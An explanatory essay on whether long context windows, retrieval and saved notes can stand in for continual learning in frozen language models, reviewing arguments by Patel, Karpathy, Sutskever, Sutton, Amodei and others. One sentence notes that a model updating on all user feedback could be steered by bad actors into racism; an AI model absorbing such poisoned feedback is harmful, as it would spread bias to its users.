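# Long context, retrieval and memory as substitutes for continual learning

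## What would it mean for a deployed model to learn?

Continual learning means gaining competence from a stream of experience while keeping what was learned before. Researchers studied it in neural networks long before large language models existed, but these models have made it a practical problem because they normally stop learning when their developers release them. A user can correct an assistant on Monday and find the correction gone on Tuesday. Developers have mostly responded by keeping information outside the model and supplying it through longer inputs, searchable stores and saved notes. People disagree about whether these additions can substitute for learning, partly because they disagree about what "learning" means.

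Suppose an employee tells an assistant on Monday that her firm writes dates day-first, so 03/04/2026 means 3 April, not 4 March. On Tuesday she opens a new conversation and asks for an invoice. Where, if anywhere, is the information she gave on Monday stored?

### Train, freeze, deploy

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. It turns input into output using a very large set of numbers called weights, which start out random. Pre-training adjusts the weights over weeks or months on an enormous body of text, and post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model, also changes the weights.

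Then the developer freezes the weights and deploys the model. Every user's conversation uses the same weights and leaves them unchanged. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a plain-language account from early 2026, explains that telling a model in a chat that it did a good job does not change its weights.

A frozen model can still change its behaviour within a conversation. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once, and everything inside the window (instructions, attached files, the conversation so far) affects its next output. After the employee's remark, the assistant can write dates day-first for the rest of Monday's conversation. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the change in behaviour comes from the context and the weights stay the same. The change ends with the conversation. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and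 colleagues, 2026) describes a new session as beginning with "partial amnesia".

The same holds for agents, which are models that work in a loop, acting through tools and seeing the results. The harness is the software around the model that runs this loop, the tools and any memory. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, after which the harness normally clears the context. An agent that spent Monday's episode sorting out the firm's invoices starts Tuesday's with no memory of that work unless the harness saved some of it.

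### Where the remark can be on Tuesday

It may be nowhere, in which case the assistant falls back on whichever date order its training made likeliest.

The information may be in a longer context, either because the employee continues Monday's conversation or because the harness copies the whole transcript into the new one. Some context windows now hold a million tokens or more, which easily fits a day's conversation but may not fit a year's.

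The information may be in a searchable store. In this approach, called retrieval, the harness stores the transcript or the firm's style guide outside the model, searches it when a request arrives and places the relevant passages in the context. But a request to "draft the Moreau invoice" does not mention dates, so the search may miss the passage about them. The system then behaves, as Zhou and colleagues put it, as though it had never remembered at all.

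What a deployed model learns may be stored in a saved note, such as "this firm writes dates day-first", that the harness supplies to later conversations. ChatGPT offers something close to this and can also refer to past chats. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, saved memories are details the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to keep, while reference to past chats does not retain every detail.

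In all three routes, the remark comes back as text in the context, and the frozen model reads it as if for the first time.

Finally, the model's weights could change. A developer could fine-tune the model on invoices with day-first dates until it wrote dates that way without being told. According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the company may also use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user has the relevant setting on, though not by default for its business and education customers. Monday's chat might therefore influence a later model, along with everyone else's chats, but too late for Tuesday's invoice. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, a 2026 overview of the field, reports that no one yet ships true online weight updates from user data at scale.

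| Where the remark sits | What changes | How long it lasts | Who can read or delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The model's input | Until the session ends or the text no longer fits | The user, who sees the conversation and can start a new one |
| Searchable store | A collection of files or past chats outside the model | Until someone deletes it, but it has an effect only when a search finds it | Whoever controls the store, often the user or the firm |
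| Saved note | A line of text that the harness supplies to later conversations | Until someone edits or deletes it | The user, in plain words, though copies may remain elsewhere |
| Weights | Numbers inside the model | Until further training alters them | No one can simply look the fact up; removing it takes more training or a direct edit to the weights |

*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gradient from weights to external memory to context, along which storage becomes easier to write to and inspect, but capacity shrinks and recall becomes less dependable. Terminology is inconsistent across this literature. For instance, some researchers use "semantic memory" to mean an external knowledge base, while others use it to mean the model's weights.

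### Why not update the weights after every chat?

The main obstacle to fine-tuning a model on each correction is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when training on new material changes the weights. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in 1989, in networks that were tiny by today's standards.

Training a network on new examples can damage its older abilities because each ability is spread across many weights, and many abilities share the same weights. Each training step adjusts those weights to reduce the error on the current examples, and nothing in the procedure protects older abilities. A model fine-tuned on day-first invoices might start writing day-first dates for American clients, or get worse at something unrelated that nobody tested. In the classical version of the problem, which Hou and colleagues set out formally, tasks arrive one after another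 and the aim is to keep the total error L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₖ low over all k tasks so far. At step k, however, the learner has the data for task k and little or nothing from the earlier tasks, so it can work directly only on the last term, Lₖ.

Forgetting is half of a wider problem that Stephen Grossberg described in the 1980s, the stability-plasticity dilemma. A learning system needs plasticity to take in new material and stability to keep the old, and increasing one tends to reduce the other. Freezing the weights gives a model complete stability but no plasticity. Unrestrained fine-tuning is the opposite extreme, since it lets the weights change freely but does nothing to protect what the model has already learned.

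Sources disagree about how severe forgetting is in current models. Transformer says it is as inevitable in large language models as it was in the early toy networks. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* is more guarded, saying that broad pre-training reduces the effect in some respects, although a small fine-tune can still damage abilities the user never tests. The guarded view fits the evidence better. Hou and colleagues cite experiments in which knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as fine-tuning went on, but also work showing that part of the measured decline was recoverable and that the underlying knowledge was still there. Developers also revise their models in successive versions without ruining them, though they do it in large batches and test in between.

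Another problem with updating the weights, besides forgetting, is that one set serves millions of people. It cannot hold a different date format for each firm unless the developer trains a separate set of add-on weights for each. Updating also requires training infrastructure and a new cycle of evaluation and safety checks every time, according to *Learning on the Job* (2026). Transformer notes that if a model updated on all user feedback, bad actors could easily make it racist.

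A note avoids most of this because adding a line to a file doesn't change the weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues on these grounds that a system can address the stability-plasticity dilemma without continuous weight updates. That seems right, but the dilemma returns in another form. The same paper acknowledges that as unmanaged stores grow, they fill up with entries that mislead later work. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent whose repair rule for one kind of bug later appears in its instructions for quite different bugs. In an office, a note to write dates day-first could similarly be applied to a letter to Chicago, where readers expect the month first.

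Something very like forgetting can also happen when what a model learns is stored as text. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) used an automatic method to rewrite a model's instructions for one task after another, leaving its weights unchanged. Performance on financial questions rose by almost 40%, then fell nearly all the way back after the method moved on to biology.

### Two senses of continual learning

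Does an assistant that gets Tuesday's invoice right because of a saved note count as having learned? *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, provides notation that helps to separate the possible answers:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

θ stands for the weights, and s for whatever the harness stores outside them, such as notes and written skills. The experience available for learning is e, U is the update procedure, and n counts the updates. On Monday, e is the conversation containing the remark. If the harness saves a note, s gains a line and θ doesn't change (θₙ₊₁ = θₙ), which is the only kind of update possible for a frozen model.

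In the strict sense, continual learning requires a lasting change in the model itself, that is, in θ. Classical research simply assumed this. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, defend a version of it for today's agents, in which durable add-on weights or a learned policy would also qualify. They accept that notes help, and they think external stores were the right thing to ship. What concerns them is competence once the notes are out of reach. A person who records a lesson in a diary has it only on consulting the diary, whereas a person who has absorbed the lesson has it everywhere. An agent that only keeps notes begins every session with the weights it started from, however thick the diary. (They add a formal argument that, under certain conditions, such an agent needs many more examples than one whose weights can change.)

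In the broad sense, learning requires only that the whole system become more competent over time. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* defines continual learning as increasing competence as the world changes, and allows any mechanism, from an edited prompt to full retraining. Chase (2026) also uses the broad sense in *Continual learning for AI agents*, where learning can happen in the model, the harness or the context. Chase was writing on the blog of LangChain, which makes software for building agents, but academic papers now commonly use the term this way too.

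Even in the broad sense, storing a note in a file does not count as learning unless it makes the system more competent. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes four checks. In the invoice example, they are preservation (whether the note still exists on Tuesday), access (whether it reached the context), utilization (whether the model used it) and effect (whether the invoice came out better). The paper also compares an agent that has its accumulated memory with the same agent after a reset, which isolates what the memory contributes.

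Not every change to a model's weights counts as learning in the strict sense, either. Test-time training updates some of a model's weights on the input it is handling. If the system then discards the update, nothing carries over to the next day.

People can agree on what a system does and still disagree about whether it has learned, because they define learning differently. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes Eko, an agent that learns by writing readable notes to its own memory. When a technique is deleted from the notes, Eko loses the corresponding skill. The paper presents this as a merit, since people can inspect and revise what the agent has learned. By the diary standard, it shows that the underlying model never acquired the skill.

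So part of the dispute over continual learning is verbal, and it goes away once each side says what it means by "learning". The rest is an empirical question about whether a frozen model with good notes can match what it would have achieved with updated weights, particularly on work the notes don't fully cover. Some proposals combine the two approaches. *Position* (2026), which argues for modular memory, proposes storing experience immediately in a fast external memory and moving some of it into the weights through occasional training.

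### Facts, skills and beliefs

The answer may well depend on what there is to learn. The date format is a fact that fits in one line of text. The difficulty is using that line at the right moment and for the right firm. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping such user-specific facts separate from an agent's general knowledge, because different retention and privacy rules apply to them.

A skill is harder to write down. Suppose the firm's suppliers use both day-first and month-first dates, and the assistant has to reconcile their invoices. A skilled person notices that 13/04 can only be day-first, that a single supplier probably sticks to one order, and that a delivery dated before its purchase order suggests a misread date. Each of these tricks fits in a note, but it is much less clear that a note can capture the judgement of when to use them. Hou and colleagues regard text summaries of tacit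 experience as brittle outside text-centred fields such as software engineering.

Revising a belief is different again, because the learner has to give something up. If the firm switches to year-first dates in June, the assistant must change its practice for new invoices and still read the old ones correctly. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* calls failure to do this "catastrophic memorizing". It tested eight methods on one small model, and some that accumulated skills steadily were poor at replacing outdated facts. Success with the date format is therefore weak evidence about the other two.

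Notes should be easier to revise because anyone can edit a line of text, but in practice the same information is stored in several places. OpenAI tells users who want to remove something ChatGPT has remembered to check the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, files and connected apps. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it. If Monday's conversation and June's announcement are both still stored, a search can return either one.

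## Why was continual learning called the main bottleneck?

Researchers often name continual learning as a major missing component of current AI, according to the abstract of the conference talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025). In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made it the centre of an argument about jobs in his essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but Patel later took it to mean something like a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

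### A hundred hours of podcast work

Patel's evidence was his own experience of building small tools to help produce the podcast, on which he had probably spent more than a hundred hours. He wanted models to turn automatic transcripts into readable prose, pick out clips worth posting and draft essays with him passage by passage. He rated them five out of ten at these jobs, even though the jobs are short, self-contained and entirely text, and so ought to suit a language model. He still hired a person to do the transcripts.

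The model's score of five out of ten bothered him less than its failure to improve. He wrote that a model's first attempt may well beat an average person's, but that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and find small improvements as they practise. His editors had become very good this way. With a model, he could only keep rewriting the instructions, which produced nothing like an employee's progress.

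Patel compared the situation to an odd way of teaching the saxophone. Normally a child blows into the instrument, listens and adjusts. In his version, the teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practised. When that fails, the teacher improves the notes for the next one. Patel argued that no one would ever learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

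The analogy is persuasive partly because playing an instrument is a physical skill. Much of what a student's fingers and lips learn can't be written down, so even perfect records would leave the next student a beginner. A language model reading notes about transcripts is in a better position because it has already read an enormous amount of edited prose. It is more like a trained musician who gets a page of advice about an unfamiliar piece. The analogy can't settle how much the notes help the model, which has to be tested by experiment.

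Patel did see models improve within a session. When he co-wrote an essay with one, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs would be bad. He would rewrite a paragraph himself and show it to the model, and its next suggestions would be good. But the model lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended.

Patel considered the obvious remedy, a long-running session that the harness periodically condenses into a summary (compaction), but expected it to be brittle outside software engineering. He reported that even in software engineering, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code would often reverse an optimisation that the two of them had worked hard to find, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

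Patel also doubted that the answer was fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training favours the successful ones. Someone has to build a practice environment and a scoring method for each task, and his editors had never needed such an environment for every part of their work. A smarter model might one day set its own exercises from a few words of feedback, but Patel thought this sounded really hard.

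### The forecasts

Patel was arguing against Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher who had said on the podcast that even if AI progress stalled, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel estimated that less than 25% of white-collar jobs would disappear if progress stopped. He thought models would do many subtasks tolerably well, but firms couldn't employ them the way they employ people. He gave no calculation for the 25% figure, so it is best read as his judgment of how much office work depends on learning the job.

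He also said he would take an even bet on 2028 for an AI that does a small firm's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week. He would take the same bet on 2032 for an AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does, such as a video editor that after six months understands his channel and audience as well as a human editor would.

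Only Patel's 2032 date is about continual learning. His doubts about taxes were about AI operating ordinary software, where a training attempt may run for two hours before anyone can tell whether it worked, and where there is little recorded computer use to train on. An AI that files taxes in 2028 would therefore be little evidence of whether he was right about continual learning.

Patel also expected that once models could learn continually, copies of one model could work in different jobs across the economy and pool what they learned, which no group of people can do. He wrote that such a system might in effect become superintelligent without any further improvement in its algorithms.

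### Skills baked in before deployment

Six months later Patel added an argument based on the companies' behaviour. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he described a supply chain of firms that build training environments in which models practise using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He called this "pre-baking" skills. People don't rehearse every program they might need before they start work. He reasoned that if models will soon learn on the job, the pre-baking is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not close.

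Patel's best example came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's work was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because the judgement depends on how the laboratory prepares its slides, and the next small task there would need another training pipeline. In his view, human labour is valuable because people can learn such tasks without anyone building a training pipeline for each one.

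The macrophage example is stronger than the inference about the companies. A company that expected its models to be learning on the job in three years would still want to sell one that could use Excel now. Patel granted that it makes sense to train fluency with browsers and other common tools once, for everybody. This leaves the narrower claim that most jobs also need a lot of knowledge specific to one firm, which no developer can put into a model beforehand.

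The December essay made the forecast more gradual. Patel expected continual learning to arrive the way in-context learning had. GPT-3 demonstrated that ability impressively in 2020, and developers have been improving it ever since. He predicted that AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that it would count as progress, but that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years, until about 2030 to 2035. His earlier date of 2032 falls within that range. He had also become more cautious about the benefits of pooled experience, which he expected to diminish. In the full text, which Vasco Grilo reposted, he wrote that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, but the millionth might see little that the others had missed.

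### Memory, sample efficiency and generalisation

Arguments about this bottleneck tend to conflate three weaknesses. A system may lack lasting memory, it may need many more examples than a person to learn the same thing (poor sample efficiency), or what it learns from some cases may help it little with others (weak generalisation). A system with excellent memory can still have the other two weaknesses, so it matters which one a critic means.

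Patel's co-writing sessions are a fairly pure case of missing memory. One rewritten paragraph was enough to improve the model's next suggestion, so it could learn from few examples and apply the lesson to new text, but it couldn't retain what it had learned.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave the fullest account of the memory problem in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *AGI is still a decade away*. He compared what a model has in its weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and what it has in its context to working memory. Ask a model about a book and the answer will often be roughly right. Paste in the chapter and the answer gets much better. Patel offered some arithmetic in support. One version of Meta's Llama 3 has 70 billion weights and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per weight, that is

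(70 × 10⁹ × 16) / (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.07 bits

of storage for every token it read. For each token in its context, the model keeps about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results, some 35 million times as much. (These numbers measure storage space, which isn't the same as how much the model learned.)

Karpathy thinks people have some way of moving the day's experience from one kind of memory to the other during sleep. Language models have no equivalent. He imagined a phase in which a model would review what had happened, generate practice material from it and train a small set of weights specific to one person. He said this is hard because a model that reflects on the same chapter ten times produces ten nearly identical reflections, and training on too much of its own output makes it worse.

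Karpathy criticised the sample efficiency of reinforcement learning. A model might try a maths problem a hundred times and get it right three times. Training then makes every step in those three attempts more likely, including any wrong turns that came before the right answer. Each attempt yields only one bit of information, whether it succeeded, which he called "sucking supervision through a straw". A person who had solved the problem would review the attempt and work out which parts had gone well.

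Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist and now head of Safe Superintelligence, considered poor generalisation the most fundamental problem. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever said current models are like the first student, but even more extreme.

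Sutskever accepted that evolution prepared people for vision and movement, which may be why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. But he argued that mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and concluded that people may have a better learning method. When Patel asked what that method was, Sutskever said he had opinions but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them. He later clarified, according to The Decoder (2025), that scaling up current methods would keep producing improvements but "something important" would still be missing.

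Better memory would not obviously fix weak generalisation. Karpathy described coding agents that kept misreading a program he was writing. He had replaced a standard component for coordinating several processors with his own code, and the agents kept trying to restore the standard one. They could read his version, but the patterns they had learned in training overrode it. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, but the example still shows how a model can have the right information and fail to act on it.

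Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, raised a more basic objection in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, from September 2025. He argued that to learn during normal life, an agent must be able to tell, as it goes, whether an action was right. An agent with a goal can tell because things go better or worse for it. In his view, a language model has no goal because it learned to imitate what people write, so it has nothing to check itself against. It may state a prediction when asked, but it won't change when the prediction fails. Patel objected that models do notice mistakes and change course within a context. Sutton wasn't persuaded, and said that in a system that learned continually, the information would just go "into the weights".

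Sutton did agree with Patel about why learning on the job is necessary. His "big world hypothesis" is that the world is too large for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance, including the habits and tastes of the people it will work with. He also treats catastrophic forgetting as a form of bad generalisation, since training an agent on one thing worsens its behaviour on others. Sutton has since cofounded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually. He calls forgetting "totally curable" in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview hosted by the investment firm Sequoia Capital.

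The three experts in these interviews disagree about what is missing, so they don't all support Patel's view of the bottleneck. Sutton thinks language models are the wrong place to start. Karpathy would keep them and add the missing parts, including continual learning. His estimate of a "decade", which he said came from intuition, is for making agents work like employees, so it also covers shortfalls in general intelligence and computer use. Sutskever comes closest to Patel. He pointed out that humans lack the general competence people associate with AGI, because they know rather little and rely on learning as they go. He would therefore deploy a superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who is ready to learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

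### The early replies

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with much of the June essay. He too doubted that AI would automate most white-collar work without further progress. But he thought Patel was wrong to treat reinforcement learning as different in kind from the way people learn. In his view, people on the job mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and models could do the same. Models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt, but he saw these as differences of degree and thought models were improving on both.

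He also suspected that Patel had generalised from an unusual job. He wrote that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably handle the podcast tasks, and that the problem was that nobody offered it as an easy product. In most useful work, he argued, other weaknesses limited models before the lack of continual learning did. His example was software engineering, where models in mid-2025 could not match a person given three hours, typically because they were bad at acting as agents or got confused.

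That example has dated quickly. In 2026 the Redwood post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of the year models would have even odds of completing some software tasks that take a person years, provided the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. This supports Greenblatt on software, since models improved on the weaknesses he named without anyone having solved continual learning. It is much weaker evidence about Patel's kind of work, because a model can run tests on its own code but has no test for whether a clip will appeal to a particular audience.

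Greenblatt expected AI to automate AI research before it matched people at learning on the job, by using more data and computing power to make up for inefficient learning. By his estimate, a human lifetime of thought takes perhaps 3 × 10²³ basic arithmetic operations, and AI companies would soon be doing training runs of 10²⁷, which is more than 3,000 lifetimes' worth. With that much computation, a model that learned as efficiently per operation as the best people would almost immediately be vastly superhuman.

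Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, disagreed with Patel mainly about timing. He put even odds on flexible online learning by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel did. He argued that once AI can write code better than any person, research will speed up, and inventions that seem to belong in 2032 will arrive within the year. In his scenario, developers fine-tune models on fresh workplace data every week, then every day, and later replace this crude method with something better, all without a sudden breakthrough.

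Patel addressed this argument in December, though without naming Kokotajlo. He found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build that ability. It isn't clear why the researcher would need the ability itself. The engineers who built the first aeroplanes couldn't fly, and a research system needs to be good at research, which may or may not require learning the way a child does. Patel's doubt is more convincing if good research depends on the judgement that people build up over years of practice.

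Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, responded to the essay almost line by line in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He thought much of the problem was how Patel used the tools. He suggested that if a few paragraphs of Patel's writing are enough to show a model his style, Patel could begin every session with a collection of good examples. If a summary drops the reason for an optimisation, the reason could go in a code comment, where the agent will see it before changing anything. In response to Patel's saxophone analogy, Mowshowitz argued that the teacher of a language model can send in the same student in the same state of mind as many times as he likes, with hundreds of thousands of words of notes and the ability to build new tools.

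Mowshowitz also thought Patel was underestimating how much time and money it takes to train people. A doctor in America needs college, medical school and years of residency, and many employees lose their firm money for years. Hardly anyone had put comparable effort into preparing a model for one job. He was inclined to bet on earlier dates than both of Patel's. He also thought that even if models never improved beyond their mid-2025 level, they would transform the economy as people built their work around them.

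His suggestions are sensible, but he had not tested them, and he said he didn't know yet whether the code comments worked. They also depend on someone noticing at the time that a reason is worth writing down, and experienced editors know much that they never notice in this way. That August, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was similarly optimistic and said the problem might be less difficult than it seems. Patel still disagrees. In August 2026, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he used the example of the saxophone students again and maintained that AI cannot do whole jobs as competently as people while it has to rely on text files written in one session for the next.

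## What is the case that context and memory are enough?

In February 2026 Patel put his argument to Anthropic's Dario Amodei in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei agreed that people learn in ways that models don't, but he thought this might not matter much, because broad training and in-context learning may already cover most of what learning on the job achieves.

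Patel had argued that companies wouldn't train models to use Excel and web browsers if those models were about to learn for themselves. Amodei replied that this training isn't meant to cover every program a model might meet. He expects practice on many kinds of task to generalise, as pre-training did. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of text (mostly fan fiction, as he remembered it) and did badly on other kinds. GPT-2 was trained on a wide sample of the internet and began to generalise. Amodei recalled giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression that nobody had taught it.

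In Amodei's account, in-context learning supplies what broad training doesn't. He described it as like human learning on the job, but "a little weaker" and more short-term. He pointed out that a million tokens would take him days or weeks to read. He said broad training and in-context learning "may just be enough" to produce a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners. He wasn't sure of that, but he was more confident that the two would bring in trillions of dollars of revenue, even if no model ever learned continually.

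Amodei's firmest claim is about economic effects, and someone could accept it while agreeing with Patel that models don't learn as employees do. Amodei's own comparison with people is consistent with Patel's view. He places pre-training somewhere between evolution and what a person learns in a lifetime, and in-context learning somewhere between a person's long-term and short-term learning. This helps explain why models need so much more text than a child does, since a model starts from random numbers and a child's brain doesn't. It also means a deployed model has nothing fully equivalent to the months an editor spends getting to know an audience.

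Amodei's remedy is a longer context. Patel objected that context windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but then stayed in roughly the same range. He added that people found models got worse with very long contexts. Amodei called this an engineering problem. Storing the intermediate results for so many tokens is expensive and awkward, and quality may decline because a model is trained on short contexts and then served with long ones.

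Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further that spring. In a podcast interview transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he says he is a little confused by the excitement about continual learning as a separate field. In his view, learning in context was the whole point of GPT-style models from GPT-3 onwards, and reinforcement learning matters because it helps them do this more efficiently. He agrees that continual learning is the goal and thinks OpenAI is already building it. His account describes learning within a single session, but it doesn't explain how a model carries a lesson from one session to the next.

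### Learning a codebase by reading it

Patel asked Amodei when a model would match one of his video editors after six months in the job. Amodei answered that a capable enough model could prepare itself by watching the earlier interviews, reading what people wrote about them online, studying the history of edits and questioning Patel and his staff. He gave this even odds of happening within one to three years. Patel had given even odds of much the same thing happening by 2032.

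Amodei thought the main obstacle was that models could not yet operate a computer reliably. Patel said that fixing this wouldn't help him because models still didn't improve with practice, though he now rated their choice of clips at perhaps seven out of ten.

Amodei then turned to programming, saying that some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code themselves and that Claude Code's lack of a year's experience at a user's company was not one of the main complaints about it. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the codebase is a kind of external memory, and he didn't know how many other jobs have one. Amodei thought this supported his own view, because if reading the code gives a model everything a new engineer would need six months to learn, then "the model just did it in the context".

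The example does show that some learning on the job is just slowly picking up what is already written down. Where the written record is good enough, a frozen model can read it and skip the six months. The example also suggests that a firm could help models do other jobs by writing more down. Patel himself has since supplied some evidence for this. In an August 2026 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he remarked that nothing stops him from starting a piece of software with OpenAI's Codex and finishing it with Claude Code. Switching would make little sense if the first agent had built up valuable experience that wasn't in the files.

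Patel's point still implies that context is enough only when the record is complete enough, though. Code is an unusually complete record because it specifies what the program does. Patel's finished videos are on record too, but they don't show which cuts an editor considered and rejected, or why. Code often omits reasons as well, and Patel's story of the reversed optimisation shows what happens when a reason is lost.

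Programming also differs from video editing in that an agent can test its own work, which makes the skill easier to train and to use. This advantage is unrelated to memory, and it may explain more of the fast progress in coding than the written record does. We can't tell from this example how much each contributed.

Patel and Amodei also disagreed about how much coding agents had achieved. Patel cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers working on code they already knew well felt more productive with AI but were about 20% less productive. Amodei answered that the benefit within Anthropic was unambiguous. He guessed that coding models now sped up the company's work by 15–20% overall, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier. The study tested models that are now long out of date, and Amodei's figure is an estimate by the head of the company that sells the models.

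### Prosaic continual learning

The blog post *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives the most detailed version of the case. The author calls the approach prosaic because it needs no breakthrough and already exists in rough form. While working on a task, a model may take in a dozen novels' worth of information, all of which fits in its context. When it finishes, it writes some short memories, such as "this company prefers German", which go into every later context. It also writes long documentation of what it did and found, which stays on disk until the model needs it in a later session.

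According to the post, the approach doesn't yet work well because writing good notes is hard. The model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy of itself wouldn't, and predict how that copy will respond to the note. Reading notes also takes skill. The author found that one model, Kimi K2.5, kept bringing up notes irrelevant to the conversation.

The author thinks developers can train both skills with ordinary reinforcement learning. They would let a model finish a task and write its notes, give the notes to a fresh copy that faces another task, and repeat this several times. The reward depends on how well all the copies do, minus a penalty for long notes. In symbols,

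R = f(r₁, …, rₙ) − g(m₁, …, mₙ, C)

where r₁ to rₙ are the scores of the n copies, m₁ to mₙ are the lengths of their memories and C is the maximum length of the context. The post leaves the functions f and g open. For the next task, the author suggests an 89% chance of a similar one, a 10% chance of a quite different one and a 1% chance of exactly the same one, and calls these numbers a random stab. The different tasks are there to teach the model when to ignore its notes, so that it doesn't write day-first dates in a letter to Chicago.

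All of this training happens before deployment. It changes the weights to make the model better at taking notes, and the weights then stay fixed as usual.

Memories that go into every context will eventually fill it. The post works through an example with a window of a million tokens, half of it reserved for the task in hand. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each, the other half lasts for

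(1,000,000 − 500,000) / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days.

By then the developer may have released a new model, which inherits the notes, compresses them and continues. The author made up these numbers and considers them pessimistic, because most memories could just point to the documentation. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last more than a year.

The post concedes that notes give a model information but don't make it more intelligent, so greater intelligence has to wait for the next release. But it argues that adults also come to know more without becoming more intelligent, and that new models arrive every few months. It adds that if the interval between releases shrank to a day or an hour, the process would be hard to distinguish from continual learning in the weights.

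The author hadn't tried any of this. The training needs a score for every later task, but much of the work Patel's editors do has no such score. Developers could train on tasks that are easy to score and hope that good note-taking carries over to the rest. Amodei relies on the same kind of generalisation. The scheme also assumes that the lessons can be put into words, unlike what Patel's saxophone students learn.

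Still, the post describes roughly where the field has gone. According to the abstract of *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, researchers now largely treat continual learning as a matter of managing context. They still worry about it, though. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the field's history, reports a growing sense that this is one of the areas where people are furthest ahead of AI.

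### Lambert's reply and the predictions for 2026

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, bases his case more on scale than on notes. Transformer quotes him as calling continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that clever people can't leave alone. He thinks that if developers keep scaling up their systems, they will get something indistinguishable from human continual learning "for free". If he is right, the difference between the system's mechanism and a person's won't matter in practice. But this is a forecast, and it leaves open which part of scaling would carry a lesson from one day to the next.

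Lambert also doubts that companies should offer actual continual learning to the public. He worries about a fast, personalised feedback loop between each user and a company-owned system, and he would rather it weren't an option, given the companies' incentives.

Others expected a solution soon. Amodei sounded optimistic in August 2025, and his colleague Sholto Douglas later predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. By February 2026, Amodei was slightly more cautious than Douglas and saw a good chance of a solution within a year or two.

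Whether Douglas was right depends on what counts as satisfying. When Amodei told Patel about Anthropic's ideas for solving continual learning, he described only one, a longer context. Someone who accepts that as a solution could say that 2026 brought steady progress. In the strict sense, which requires a lasting change in the model, the prediction had not come true by August, when Patel was still discussing what would change "once we have continual learning". That evidence does not cover the last months of the year.

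### What agents did unaided in late 2026

Frozen models have improved quickly. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) published forecasts in mid-January, and by early March its forecast for the length of software tasks that AI could complete already looked too conservative. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that publicly available models were quickly getting better at abilities relevant to AI R&D, and that these abilities were getting harder to measure.

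The most useful figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often coding agents finish, without human help, the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

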